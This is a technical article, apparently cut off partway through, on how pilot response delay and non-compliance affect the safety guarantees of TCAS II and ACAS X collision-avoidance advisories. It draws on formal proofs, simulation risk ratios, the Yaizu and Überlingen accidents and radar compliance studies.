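# Pilot response delay and compliance in the safety guarantees of aircraft collision-avoidance advisories

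## How collision-avoidance advisories work, and what a safety guarantee for them says

An airborne collision-avoidance system is an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft and, when there is a risk of collision, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical rate. It works independently of air traffic control and is the last safeguard when route planning and controllers' instructions fail to keep aircraft apart. TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, has flown on large passenger and cargo aircraft since the 1990s. Its successor is the ACAS X family, with Xa for large crewed aircraft, Xu for uncrewed aircraft and Xr for rotorcraft. The European Union (2025) requires either TCAS II or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers.

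On most aircraft, neither system moves the controls. The pilot hears the instruction, disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Any claim about how well either system prevents collisions therefore includes an assumption about how soon, how strongly and how reliably the pilot responds.

### From transponder reply to advisory

TCAS II interrogates the transponders of surrounding aircraft, the same devices that answer air traffic control's radar. It calculates an aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and reads the altitude from the reply. Direction is harder to measure. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, says the bearing error is usually 5° or less but sometimes exceeds 30°, which is too inaccurate for steering a turn. Airliners also manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, according to *Aircraft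 Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field. TCAS II and ACAS Xa give only vertical instructions. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it never issues an instruction to manoeuvre in response to one that does not report its altitude.

The computer issues alerts based on the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which it estimates roughly by dividing the distance between them by the rate at which it is shrinking. An alert at a fixed distance would give much less warning of a military jet than of a light aircraft. Typically 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, the pilot hears "Traffic, traffic" and looks for the other aircraft, but must not yet manoeuvre. If the threat persists, a resolution advisory (RA) follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, though some encounter geometries leave less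 time. An RA is an instruction to reach, keep or avoid a range of vertical rates. Engineers call the aircraft that receives it the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder.

Four advisories are enough to follow most of the argument about pilots:

| Advisory | What the pilot must do | Delay assumed in design | Acceleration assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Keep the vertical rate at zero or below | 5 s | 0.25 g |
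| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Climb at that rate or faster | 5 s | 0.25 g |
| Strengthen to 2,500 ft/min | Climb at the higher rate or faster | 2.5 to 3 s | about 0.33 g |
| Reverse | Stop climbing and descend, or the other way round | 2.5 s | about 0.33 g |

The two right-hand columns make up the standard pilot response. The documents differ a little on the later advisories. EUROCONTROL expects the pilot to start within 2½ seconds and pull ⅓ g. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association, IATA, uses 0.35 g, a figure from the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allows 3 seconds for a strengthened advisory. These differences are slightly more than rounding, since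 half a second at 2,500 ft/min changes the aircraft's height by about 20 ft.

TCAS II chooses its advisory in two steps, as Katz and colleagues describe it. The computer first projects a standard climb and a standard descent and keeps the direction that leaves more vertical distance at closest approach. It then projects the advisories available in that direction and picks the mildest one that still gives the required separation, 400 ft in their illustration. In every projection, the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates steadily. This assumption helps set the size of the manoeuvre, so it matters even before anyone evaluates the system's safety. The advisory is only as strong as it needs to be for a pilot who responds in five seconds, and a slower pilot who flies it ends up with less separation than the computer projected. ACAS X replaces these rules with a table of scores that engineers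 compute in advance by optimisation, treating the pilot's delay as random.

After issuing an RA, the computer re-evaluates it every second and can weaken, strengthen or reverse it. The spoken instruction for a reversal usually includes the word "NOW" ("Descend, descend NOW").

### How two equipped aircraft pick opposite directions

When the intruder also carries TCAS II or ACAS Xa, the two computers must avoid sending both aircraft the same way. The computer that first declares the other aircraft a threat picks a direction for its own aircraft and sends the other a restriction, such as "do not pass above", over the transponders' data link. The other computer then picks the opposite direction. Occasionally, both pick the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its advisory while the other keeps its own. EUROCONTROL calls the term "coordination"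 misleading because the computers don't negotiate; each only transmits its intended direction.

The message gives the direction of the advisory but not the pilot's response to it. If the intruder's crew manoeuvres in the opposite direction or ignores the advisory, the ownship can detect this only by tracking the intruder's altitude. The remedy is another reversal, which the logic generally permits once per encounter for this purpose. Most encounters do not reach this stage. EUROCONTROL's monitoring found an RA on only one of two equipped aircraft in 80% of cases and on both in 16%. A prompt response by the first aircraft often makes an RA on the second unnecessary.

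### What counts as a near miss, and what counts as compliance

Analysts score these systems by near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which occur when two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same moment. The forbidden volume around the ownship is therefore a flat disc. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate below 0.1 for the probability that an NMAC is also a collision. The definition lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point, whatever its shape.

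The response delay, δ, is the time from the display of an RA to the start of the pilot's manoeuvre. Compliance means flying the advised vertical rate, in the advised direction, in time. Researchers set different thresholds in each study for how closely and how soon the pilot must match the rate. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe two ways of scoring the same surveillance recordings. The first requires every aircraft to meet published vertical rates, while the second gives credit to a pilot who has to change from a climb to a descent and has not finished. The same flight can pass one test and fail the other, so a compliance rate means little unless its threshold is also reported.

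### Two kinds of guarantee

"The system is safe" can mean two quite different things.

It can mean a theorem. Jeannin and colleagues built a hybrid system, a model that joins discrete decisions (the advisories) with continuous motion (the aircraft), and had a computer check their proofs about it. For each advisory they worked out a safe region, the set of encounter states from which following that advisory prevents an NMAC. To picture it, take every path the ownship may fly under the advisory and drag the puck along each one. An intruder that the puck never touches is in the safe region. With *r* for the horizontal distance between the aircraft and *h* for the vertical one, the result has this form:

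> If the encounter starts in the safe region for the advisory and for δ, and the pilot begins to comply within δ seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, then at every later moment |*r*| > 500 ft or |*h*| > 100 ft.

The theorem involves no probabilities. It covers every pilot who meets its condition, including one who starts early or climbs harder than the RA requires. It also assumes that the intruder holds its vertical rate and that the relative horizontal velocity stays constant. Jeannin and colleagues concede that such restrictions weaken the overall guarantee. The pilot's response is a premise of the theorem and also affects the shape of the safe region, which shrinks as δ grows. If the pilot breaks the premise, the theorem no longer applies, but this does not mean that an NMAC will occur.

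The other kind of guarantee is a statistical estimate. Analysts fit a model of encounters to radar data (nine months of tracks over much of the continental United States, for the models made before ACAS X), draw a great many encounters from it, and simulate each with and without the system. The result is the risk ratio:

> *R* = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it), over the same encounters.

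An *R* of 0.1 means that the system reduces NMACs by nine-tenths, after counting any it causes. The FAA, the United States aviation regulator, reported in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) that, based on safety studies, TCAS II was expected to induce a few critical NMACs while cutting the total to less than a tenth. Katz and colleagues give an estimate from earlier simulations in which TCAS divides collision risk by about 8 (a ratio of roughly 0.125) when one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 (roughly 0.016) when both carry it and respond to their RAs.

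The phrase "and respond to their RAs" brings in the pilot. Every simulated encounter needs a simulated pilot, whose response delay is either fixed or drawn at random, so *R* depends on the pilot model as well as the avionics. If real pilots depart from that model, the estimate gradually becomes less accurate, whereas the theorem stops applying as soon as its assumptions about the pilot fail. But the estimate covers rare failures only as well as the sampling does. Katz and colleagues note that for an NMAC probability of one in a billion, plain simulation needs billions of encounters. Even then it has not examined every case, whereas a proof covers every case within its assumptions.

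### What one second of delay costs

Take the simplest dangerous encounter. Both aircraft are level at the same altitude on a collision course, and the ownship receives an RA to climb at 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s. The pilot does nothing for δ seconds and then accelerates upward at 0.25 g, about 8 ft/s². Reaching 25 ft/s takes about 3 seconds. Over those seconds the average rate is only half the target, which costs 25²/(2 × 8), or 39 ft, compared with an aircraft that could change its rate instantly. Let *T* be the time from the RA until the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. Once the ownship has reached the target rate, its height gain at *T* is

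> height gain ≈ 25(*T* − δ) − 39 ft.

This is the path from which Jeannin and colleagues construct their safe region, shifted by the delay and with the ownship level until the pilot acts. With *T* = 15 s, near the short end of the usual warning, the results are:

| Response delay δ | Height gain at *T* = 15 s | NMAC? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 211 ft | No |
| 8 s | 136 ft | No |
| 9 s | 111 ft | No |
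| 10 s | 86 ft | Yes |

Each further second of delay reduces the margin by 25 ft, leaving none at a delay of about 9.4 seconds. With 35 seconds of warning, the same pilot could wait almost half a minute. The delay that a guarantee can tolerate therefore varies with how much time the encounter leaves.

The table gives both forms of guarantee. The theorem is that, from this state and with an intruder that stays level, no pilot who holds level and then complies within 9 seconds has an NMAC. No such theorem exists for a pilot who takes 10 seconds, because the state lies outside the safe region for that delay. The estimate depends on the mix of pilots. In a hypothetical population where nine out of ten start to comply after 5 seconds and one out of ten after 10, this encounter always ends in an NMAC without the system and does so one time in ten with it, so *R* = 0.1. If one in five pilots were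 slow, *R* would double with the same software.

A strengthened advisory can compensate for a late start. Suppose the pilot has not responded after 7 seconds and the system increases the required rate to 2,500 ft/min. If the pilot starts 2.5 seconds later at ⅓ g, the gain at 15 seconds is about 148 ft, compared with just under 100 ft for a start at the same moment towards the original 1,500 ft/min. But this requires a pilot who missed the five-second mark to respond to the new advisory within 2.5 seconds.

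### Late, weak, absent and opposite responses

"Non-compliance" lumps together four failures with very different consequences.

The table covers late responses. A weak response is in the right direction but has too little vertical rate or acceleration. If the pilot starts on time but settles at 500 ft/min, the ownship gains about 79 ft and the NMAC happens. Halving the acceleration does less harm, since the ownship still gains about 172 ft. With an absent response, the ownship gains nothing, and its only protection is what the other aircraft does.

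An opposite response, a manoeuvre contrary to the advisory, is the worst of the four when both aircraft have RAs. If the intruder in the example has a descend RA and a standard pilot, and both crews comply, the aircraft end up about 422 ft apart. If the ownship's pilot does nothing, the intruder's descent alone separates them by 211 ft, which is still safe here. If the ownship's pilot descends with the same timing as the intruder, the separation is zero. The FAA booklet records opposite manoeuvres in a near miss over Japan in 2001 and in the collision at Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Katz and colleagues recount that one crew at Überlingen followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with its RA.

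A late response to one advisory can also become a wrong response to the next. According to EUROCONTROL, TCAS II may abandon the original direction if a pilot is slow to respond to a climb or descend RA while the aircraft is moving the opposite way at more than 2,500 ft/min. It then announces "Maintain vertical speed, maintain", without the warning word "NOW". By then the pilot may be halfway through the manoeuvre required by the first RA, and the current vertical rate may already be in the red zone of the display. ACAS Xa does not use this advisory and instead announces a climb or descent with "NOW".

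### When a pilot may decline

Pilots must follow an RA unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings outrank an RA, particularly below 2,500 ft above the ground. TCAS II applies part of this ranking automatically. A wind-shear or ground-proximity warning removes any active RA and blocks new ones until 10 seconds after the warning ends, and the system issues no RAs at all below about 1,000 ft. The crew must judge the rest. TCAS II can also suppress climb advisories that an aircraft type lacks the performance to fly, but on most aircraft the installer fixes those limits in the wiring, so they do not change with the aircraft's condition on a given flight.

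A resolution advisory (RA) takes priority over a controller's instruction, so a contrary instruction does not justify declining it. Seeing an aircraft out of the window does not justify declining it either. IATA and EUROCONTROL warn that the visible aircraft may not be the one that triggered the RA. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an RA "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

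A pilot who rightly obeys a stall warning instead of an RA violates the theorem's premise just as much as one who freezes, so the guarantee covers neither case. A simulation that assumes every pilot follows every RA also omits both.

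## The fixed five-second response in TCAS II, and the first evidence against it (1981 to 2010)

American work on a collision-avoidance system began in the mid-1950s, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. The FAA named the programme TCAS in 1981. After another collision in 1986, at Cerritos in California, Congress made the system compulsory on large airliners, and the first commercial units flew in 1990. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) recount this history in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. They worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the surveillance half of the system. The research company MITRE developed the other half, the threat logic, which chooses the RAs and contains a model of the pilot.

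### One pilot for every encounter

The model is deterministic. Every projection uses the standard response, and the intruder continues in a straight line. Let *v*₀ be the ownship's present vertical rate, *v*₁ the advised rate, *a* the acceleration, δ the delay and *τ* the time to closest approach. If there is time to reach the advised rate, the projected change in height is

> *v*₀δ + *v*₁(*τ* − δ) − (*v*₁ − *v*₀)² / 2*a*

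With *v*₀ = 0 this is the height-gain formula of the previous section. In the general form, the height gained falls by *v*₁ − *v*₀, the full change in vertical rate that the RA requires, for each extra second of delay.

Kuchar and Drumm give an example in which the ownship is descending at 1,000 ft/min. The mildest advisory that still produces 400 ft of separation is to slow the descent to 500 ft/min. If the intruder were 100 ft higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 ft higher, "climb". A pilot who responds one second later than modelled loses about 8 ft of separation when slowing the descent and about 42 ft when climbing. The fixed delay therefore matters most in encounters that call for the largest manoeuvre.

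Kuchar and Drumm present the five-second delay and the quarter-g acceleration as assumptions of the logic and cite no measurements of pilots to support them. Their account explains why designers could not simply assume a slower pilot. A slower pilot needs an earlier alert, but straight-line projections become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Kuchar and Drumm put the limit for accurate decisions at 30 to 40 seconds ahead. Earlier alerts also mean more unnecessary ones, which may lead pilots to distrust the system.

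The shorter delay for later advisories fits the same constraint, since only a few seconds may remain when the computer reverses an RA.

### The first proofs, and the pilots they left out

Simulation was the main way of checking TCAS in the 1990s. Lygeros, Livadas and Lynch, three computer scientists at MIT, objected on their project page, *Formal Verification of the TCAS Algorithms*, that even a small change to the software could require repeating many simulation runs. They wanted a stronger check and set out to prove that, under stated assumptions, TCAS keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart.

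*On the Formal Verification of the TCAS Conflict Resolution Algorithms*, a 1997 conference paper by Lygeros and Lynch, presents a hybrid model with separate components for the aircraft, the sensors, the threat logic, the data link and the pilot. The pilot component allows a wider range of responses than the one inside TCAS. Whenever a new advisory arrives, the pilot can follow it by waiting for any delay between a lower and an upper bound, then accelerating steadily to the advised rate. The pilot can also choose not to follow it and apply any vertical acceleration within the normal range.

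Their theorem uses only the obedient half of this model. It covers two aircraft, both with TCAS, neither accelerating horizontally, and both with pilots who follow every advisory. It also takes for granted that the two computers eventually settle on fixed, opposite directions. Let *d* be the time by which both aircraft have reached their advised rates, and *T* the time to closest horizontal approach. In simplified form, the proof tracks the quantity

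> *S* = Δ*z* − *w d* + *u*(*T* − *d*)

Here Δ*z* is the height of the climbing aircraft above the descending one, *w* is the fastest rate at which the two could approach each other vertically before they comply, and *u* is the rate at which the advised manoeuvres separate them, less an allowance for sensor error. Lygeros and Lynch show that *S*, recalculated during the encounter, never falls. If *S* starts at or above the separation that TCAS treats as adequate, the aircraft have at least that separation when they are horizontally closest.

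The term *w d* allows for an unpredictable pilot in the proof. Suppose both aircraft start at the same height, either may drift the wrong way at up to 1,500 ft/min before complying, and the advised rates are 1,500 ft/min up and down. Then *w* and *u* are both 50 ft/s, ignoring sensor error. Five seconds of delay plus about six to turn a descent into a climb make *d* about 11 seconds, so *T* has to be at least 30 seconds to guarantee 400 ft of separation. Two standard pilots who stay level during the delay get slightly more than 400 ft in 15 seconds. Many RAs come less than 30 seconds before closest approach, and a guarantee this cautious would not cover them.

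Lygeros and Lynch acknowledged that they had assumed, but not yet proved, that the advisories settle. They listed a third aircraft, turning flight and a pilot who ignores the advisory as later extensions. In a 1999 paper, Livadas, Lygeros and Lynch argued that a usable model of TCAS must capture the pilots as well as the software, and they developed the case study in *High-level modeling and analysis of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (2000).

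The 1997 model included a feature of a new TCAS version then in testing: the computer could reverse an RA, mainly because pilots might not follow the original one. Against an unequipped intruder, it could reverse whenever its projections favoured the other direction. Against an equipped one, only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal, and only once. To decide whether the existing RA was still adequate, the computer used the same projection as before, which assumed that the pilot was complying, even though reversals were meant mainly for pilots who were not.

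### Yaizu, 31 January 2001

Two Japan Airlines flights carrying 677 people in total nearly collided off Yaizu, on Japan's Pacific coast. Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing towards 39,000 ft while Flight 958, a DC-10, was cruising at 37,000 ft. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission used the flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings to reconstruct the encounter in its 2002 report.

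At 15:54:15, a conflict alert appeared on the controllers' screen. A trainee controller confused the two aircraft and, at 15:54:27, began telling the 747 to descend to 35,000 ft. The 747's captain disconnected the autopilot at 15:54:32 and reduced thrust. At 15:54:34, the DC-10 received an RA to descend, and one second later the 747 received an RA to climb. On the radio recording, "Climb, climb, climb" can be heard in the 747's cockpit while the crew acknowledges the controller's instruction to descend.

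The DC-10's crew followed its RA, disconnecting the autopilot after five seconds. Four seconds later, at 15:54:43, both the DC-10 and the 747 began to descend. From 15:54:51 to 15:55:06, their recorded altitudes never differed by more than 100 ft.

The trainee controller twice told the DC-10 to turn and got no answer. The supervisor then told "JAL957", a flight that did not exist, to descend, and told the 747 to climb, and again got no answer. At 15:55:05, the 747's nose went down further while the DC-10's crew moved the controls from nose-down to nose-up. Both manoeuvres went against the RAs then in force. The aircraft passed about six seconds later, with the 747 underneath. The 747's captain estimated the vertical gap at about 10 metres. The recorded altitudes, which contain some error, suggest about 200 ft (60 metres). The 747's abrupt manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine of them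 seriously.

The captain said he was aware of the RA but kept descending because he had already started down, judged that continuing was the best way to avoid a collision, and feared a stall if he pulled up with the engines near idle. He had also trusted the controller to know about all the traffic. He believed the DC-10 was level at 37,000 ft, but it was descending alongside him. His traffic display began showing the DC-10's descent at 15:54:54, about 11 seconds after it started.

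In June 2001, the investigators' interim report urged the government to study how pilots react to collision warnings, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). The final report, dated 12 July 2002, asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to make its rules explicit about complying with an RA and the danger of manoeuvring against one. The same combination of instructions had already led to a collision on 1 July 2002.

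### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 ft over southern Germany at night, under Zurich air traffic control. Both aircraft had TCAS. The sequence of events below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
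|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend to 35,000 ft | |
| 21:34:56 | RA to climb; pilot pushes the control column forward | RA to descend |
| 21:34:58 | | Crew disconnects the autopilot and starts down |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot reads out "climb"; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:02 | Pilot pulls back; the descent rate stops increasing | |
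| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction; crew acknowledges | |
| 21:35:05 | Pilot pushes forward again; descent soon exceeds 2,000 ft/min | |
| 21:35:10 | | RA strengthens; descent rate about 1,500 ft/min |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | RA strengthens to "increase climb"; copilot again says "climb" | Descent rate about 2,600 ft/min |
| 21:35:27 | Pilot pulls back | |
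| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew noticed the advisory and discussed it. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed it out twice, but the instructor in the right-hand seat, whom the BFU regarded as the pilot in command, had already told the flying pilot to descend. Three seconds after the discussion began, the flying pilot pulled back on the control column. The descent resumed after the controller repeated the instruction to descend and placed the conflicting traffic to the right, at two o'clock, although the Boeing was on the left.

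The Boeing's crew complied, but they did not fly the standard response either. They acted after about two seconds instead of five, but pushed with about 0.1 g instead of 0.25 g. They reached 1,500 ft/min about 14 seconds after the RA, compared with about 8 in the model. If their descent rate built up evenly, they had lost about 150 ft by then, compared with 186 ft for the standard pilot, so their earlier start made up for most of the weaker push.

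If the Tupolev's crew had done nothing, their aircraft would have stayed at 36,000 ft, and the 1,110 ft the Boeing descended before the collision would have separated the two. At Yaizu, the DC-10 descended about 1,300 ft, and if the 747 had levelled off, nearly all of that would have remained as separation. In both encounters, the crew that manoeuvred against its advisory cancelled the separation that the compliant crew had created.

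The BFU named two immediate causes: the controllers noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instructions, contrary to its RA. It also blamed the instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines, which were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. All five people in the Tupolev's cockpit were licensed at the highest Russian performance class, and four had recorded dates for TCAS training, but none had practised full flight scenarios in a simulator.

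Japan's investigators wanted RAs to take precedence over controllers' instructions (Fullbrook, 2002), and the BFU made a similar recommendation. ICAO amended its regulations in November 2003, according to FindZebra's online reference entry *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. The amendment addressed the conflict of authority that the Tupolev's crew had faced, but it did not change the software, which had failed to help a crew that did comply.

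### Why no reversal came, and what version 7.1 changed

Had both RAs reversed in time, the Tupolev's crew would have received an instruction to descend, which they were already doing, and the Boeing's crew an instruction to climb. Kuchar and Drumm examine why this did not happen. Version 7, the software of the time, reversed an RA between two equipped aircraft only under four conditions:

1. The aircraft with the lower transponder address starts the reversal.
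2. The projection for the present RA shows too little separation.
3. The projection for the reversed RA shows enough.
4. The aircraft are at least 100 ft apart vertically, so that they do not reverse just as they cross.

The Tupolev had the lower address, so only its computer could start a reversal, and that computer was projecting that the Tupolev would climb. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, both descending at 1,800 ft/min, and will collide in 20 seconds if neither changes course. If the pilot with the climb RA responds after a full five-second delay, the height formula above puts that aircraft about 640 ft above the other. With only five seconds left, the formula gives just 100 ft of separation even if the pilot pulls up immediately. This simplified case agrees with Kuchar and Drumm's report that the Tupolev's projection showed adequate separation until the last few seconds.

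Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have prevented the collision. Its computer would have calculated that the current RA was inadequate and a climb adequate, but the aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other vertically throughout, so the fourth condition would have blocked the reversal. The altitudes recorded at Yaizu would also have failed that condition for most of the encounter.

EUROCONTROL-funded researchers proposed two changes. The first would have the computer compare its own aircraft's recent vertical motion with the RA and, if the two did not match, project the aircraft's current vertical rate instead of the expected response. The second would remove the 100-ft condition. Kuchar and Drumm write that the two changes together would have produced reversals at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority.

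Lincoln Laboratory tested the proposal by simulating encounters in which both aircraft carried TCAS and one crew did not follow its RA. Among the encounters where the change made a difference, it increased vertical separation in 92%, prevented an NMAC that the existing software allowed in 22%, and caused one that the existing software avoided in 2%. Kuchar and Drumm warn that reversing an RA is often the wrong decision, because the computer's estimates lag behind sudden manoeuvres.

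It is harder to establish how badly the fix was needed. Monitoring in Europe identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which one crew flew opposite to its RA, TCAS did not reverse the RA, and a collision or near miss followed. From these, EUROCONTROL estimated that such situations arose more than fifty times a year over Europe and would cause a collision every four years. Lincoln's own simulations predicted one collision every three years over Europe without any TCAS. If both figures were correct, TCAS would have lengthened the time between collisions by at most a year, so at least one of them is probably too pessimistic.

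Lincoln found two events of the same kind in the Boston area after mid-2004. In one, in April 2005, an airliner's crew followed a descend RA and then an "increase descent" RA. The other aircraft had no TCAS, and its pilot also descended, presumably after seeing the airliner. TCAS reversed the RA as the two aircraft passed, 0.3 nautical miles and 100 ft apart. Lincoln judged the American rate comparable to the European one, but two events are weak evidence for that.

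Version 7.1 addressed the reversal problem. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009) lists a second fault that the new version was meant to correct: pilots sometimes responded the wrong way to the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which does not specify a direction.

The revised reversal logic no longer depends on the deviating crew flying as projected, but it depends more on the other crew. A crew that has obeyed a descend RA must now promptly follow a climb RA. Under the standard response to a reversal, going from a 1,500 ft/min descent to a 1,500 ft/min climb takes about 7 seconds, made up of 2.5 seconds of delay and nearly 5 seconds of acceleration at a third of a g.

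### Thirteen per cent in Boston

The accidents showed that crews did not always respond as the model assumed, but not how often this happened. Lincoln Laboratory could measure the frequency because an aircraft's transponder notifies ground radar whenever TCAS issues an RA. From June 2005 to January 2006, the laboratory monitored the airspace within 60 nautical miles of its radar at Lexington, Massachusetts. It recorded 1,725 RAs over about 190 days and 200,000 flight hours, or roughly nine a day.

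Kuchar and Drumm report that pilots responded to 13% of climb RAs within five seconds and reached 1,500 ft/min, as the model assumes. In 63%, pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and in the remaining 24% they manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Kuchar and Drumm give the total number of RAs but not the number of climb RAs, so the margin of error on these percentages is unknown.

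The 13% also comes from a strict test. Kuchar and Drumm timed the delay up to the point where the vertical rate had changed by 400 ft/min. At 0.25 g, that change takes 0.8 seconds, so a pilot who started at exactly five seconds would be recorded as taking nearly six. The radar updated the aircraft's position only every five seconds, so the delay could be compared only roughly with a five-second threshold. Some of the 63% may have matched the standard response, or come close to it.

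The opposite responses are harder to explain as measurement error, but the setting may account for some of them. American controllers often let pilots keep their own distance by eye in good weather. Many of the RAs came on the approaches to two parallel runways at Boston's Logan Airport, where aircraft routinely fly close together. RAs in Boston were about ten times as frequent as in European terminal airspace. Kuchar and Drumm believe that some of the pilots who went the wrong way had seen the other aircraft and decided that the RA was unnecessary. That decision may have been reasonable in a given encounter, but a pilot can also be looking at the wrong aircraft or, like the captain at Yaizu, misjudge what the right one is doing, and a chase starts when a pilot manoeuvres opposite to the RA.

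So the Boston percentages describe everyday RAs, most of which would not have ended in a collision anyway, and they are poor evidence of what crews do in the rare encounter that would. They do show that the typical pilot does not respond as the standard assumes. Later radar studies with larger samples tested how far this pattern holds elsewhere.

### What a missing response does to the risk ratio

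Lincoln also ran its simulations on a model of European encounters. When both aircraft carried TCAS and both pilots responded properly, the risk ratio was about 0.02, a fifty-fold reduction in risk. With the same software, the ratio rose to 0.23, little more than a four-fold reduction, when one of the two pilots did not respond.

The second figure is worse than the 0.125 that Katz and colleagues cite for encounters where only one aircraft has TCAS. The two figures come from different simulations and are only loosely comparable, but the rules for reversals are one possible reason for the difference. The ownship's computer is free to reverse its RA against an unequipped intruder, but it may have to wait for the other computer when the intruder is equipped and its pilot ignores the RA.

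Real traffic mixes the two cases. Suppose that each pilot, independently, fails to respond with a certain probability, and that when neither responds the system changes nothing, so that *R* = 1. Weighting the Lincoln figures accordingly gives:

| Pilots who do not respond | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.37 |

If one pilot in ten does not respond, the remaining risk more than triples. This calculation understates the risk because it leaves out opposite manoeuvres and treats everyone who responds as a standard pilot, which most of the Boston pilots were not. It also assumes that the two crews respond independently, which is doubtful because clear weather tempts both to rely on their eyes. Kuchar and Drumm plotted the years between collisions over Europe against the share of crews who followed their RAs, and the interval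 grew sharply as that share rose. The revised reversal logic lengthened it further, and they recommended combining the software upgrade with better training and procedures for crews.

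## Random pilot response in the design of ACAS X (2008 to 2018)

Version 7.1 fixed one way in which TCAS II could fail when a crew obeyed its advisory. Meanwhile, Lincoln Laboratory was working on a replacement for the whole logic. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), the laboratory's report for the FAA, says that the TCAS rules were hand-crafted over many years and that some had lost their justification. Katz and colleagues add that changing any rule could alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that were hard to predict.

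The alternative to writing rules was to model how aircraft and pilots behave, including the uncertainty, and assign a penalty to each outcome engineers wanted to avoid. A computer would then find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for every situation. ACAS X came out of this work. It computes its advisories by averaging over many possible pilot responses, weighting each by its probability.

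### An encounter as a decision problem

The model behind ACAS X is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities and costs. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method plainly. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) had already added the pilot's response to the model, using an ownship with the system and an intruder without one.

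Seven variables make up the state. Six describe the motion: the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the horizontal distance, the relative horizontal speed and its direction. The seventh records the current advisory and what the pilot is doing about it. Each second, the computer can issue no advisory, tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min, or strengthen, weaken, reverse or end an advisory already in force. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer set these costs:

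| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.000001 |

Only the ratios between the penalties affect which advisory is chosen. With these numbers, a first advisory is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point, ignoring the penalty for any later change. A designer who wants fewer nuisance alerts can raise the 0.01 penalty and accept more NMACs.

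Let *J*ₖ(*s*, *a*) be the expected total cost from state *s*, with *k* seconds left until the aircraft are horizontally close, if the computer takes action *a* now and the best available action in every later second. Then

> *J*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × min *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *C* is the immediate cost and *T* is the probability that *s*′ comes next. The sum runs over all next states *s*′, and the minimum over all next actions *a*′. Dynamic programming calculates the costs backwards from *k* = 0, where the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically and 0 otherwise. The costs at each second determine the costs one second earlier, back to 39 seconds. In each state, the best action is the one with the lowest *J*.

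Because of the minimum inside the sum, the recursion, unlike a TCAS II projection, includes the option of strengthening or reversing the advisory later if the pilot does not respond, and the cost of doing so.

In practice, *k* is uncertain because the intruder may turn. Advisories affect only vertical motion, so Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer solve the horizontal and vertical parts separately. One set of tables holds the probability that the aircraft come horizontally close in *k* seconds, and another holds *J*ₖ. In flight, the computer averages *J*ₖ over *k*, weighted by those probabilities. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the optimisation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes.

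### A delay drawn second by second

When the first advisory appears, the modelled pilot responds at once with probability 1/6. A pilot who does not respond has the same 1/6 chance in the next second, and in every second after that. The delay therefore follows a geometric distribution:

> P(δ = *n*) = (5/6)ⁿ × 1/6, for *n* = 0, 1, 2, …

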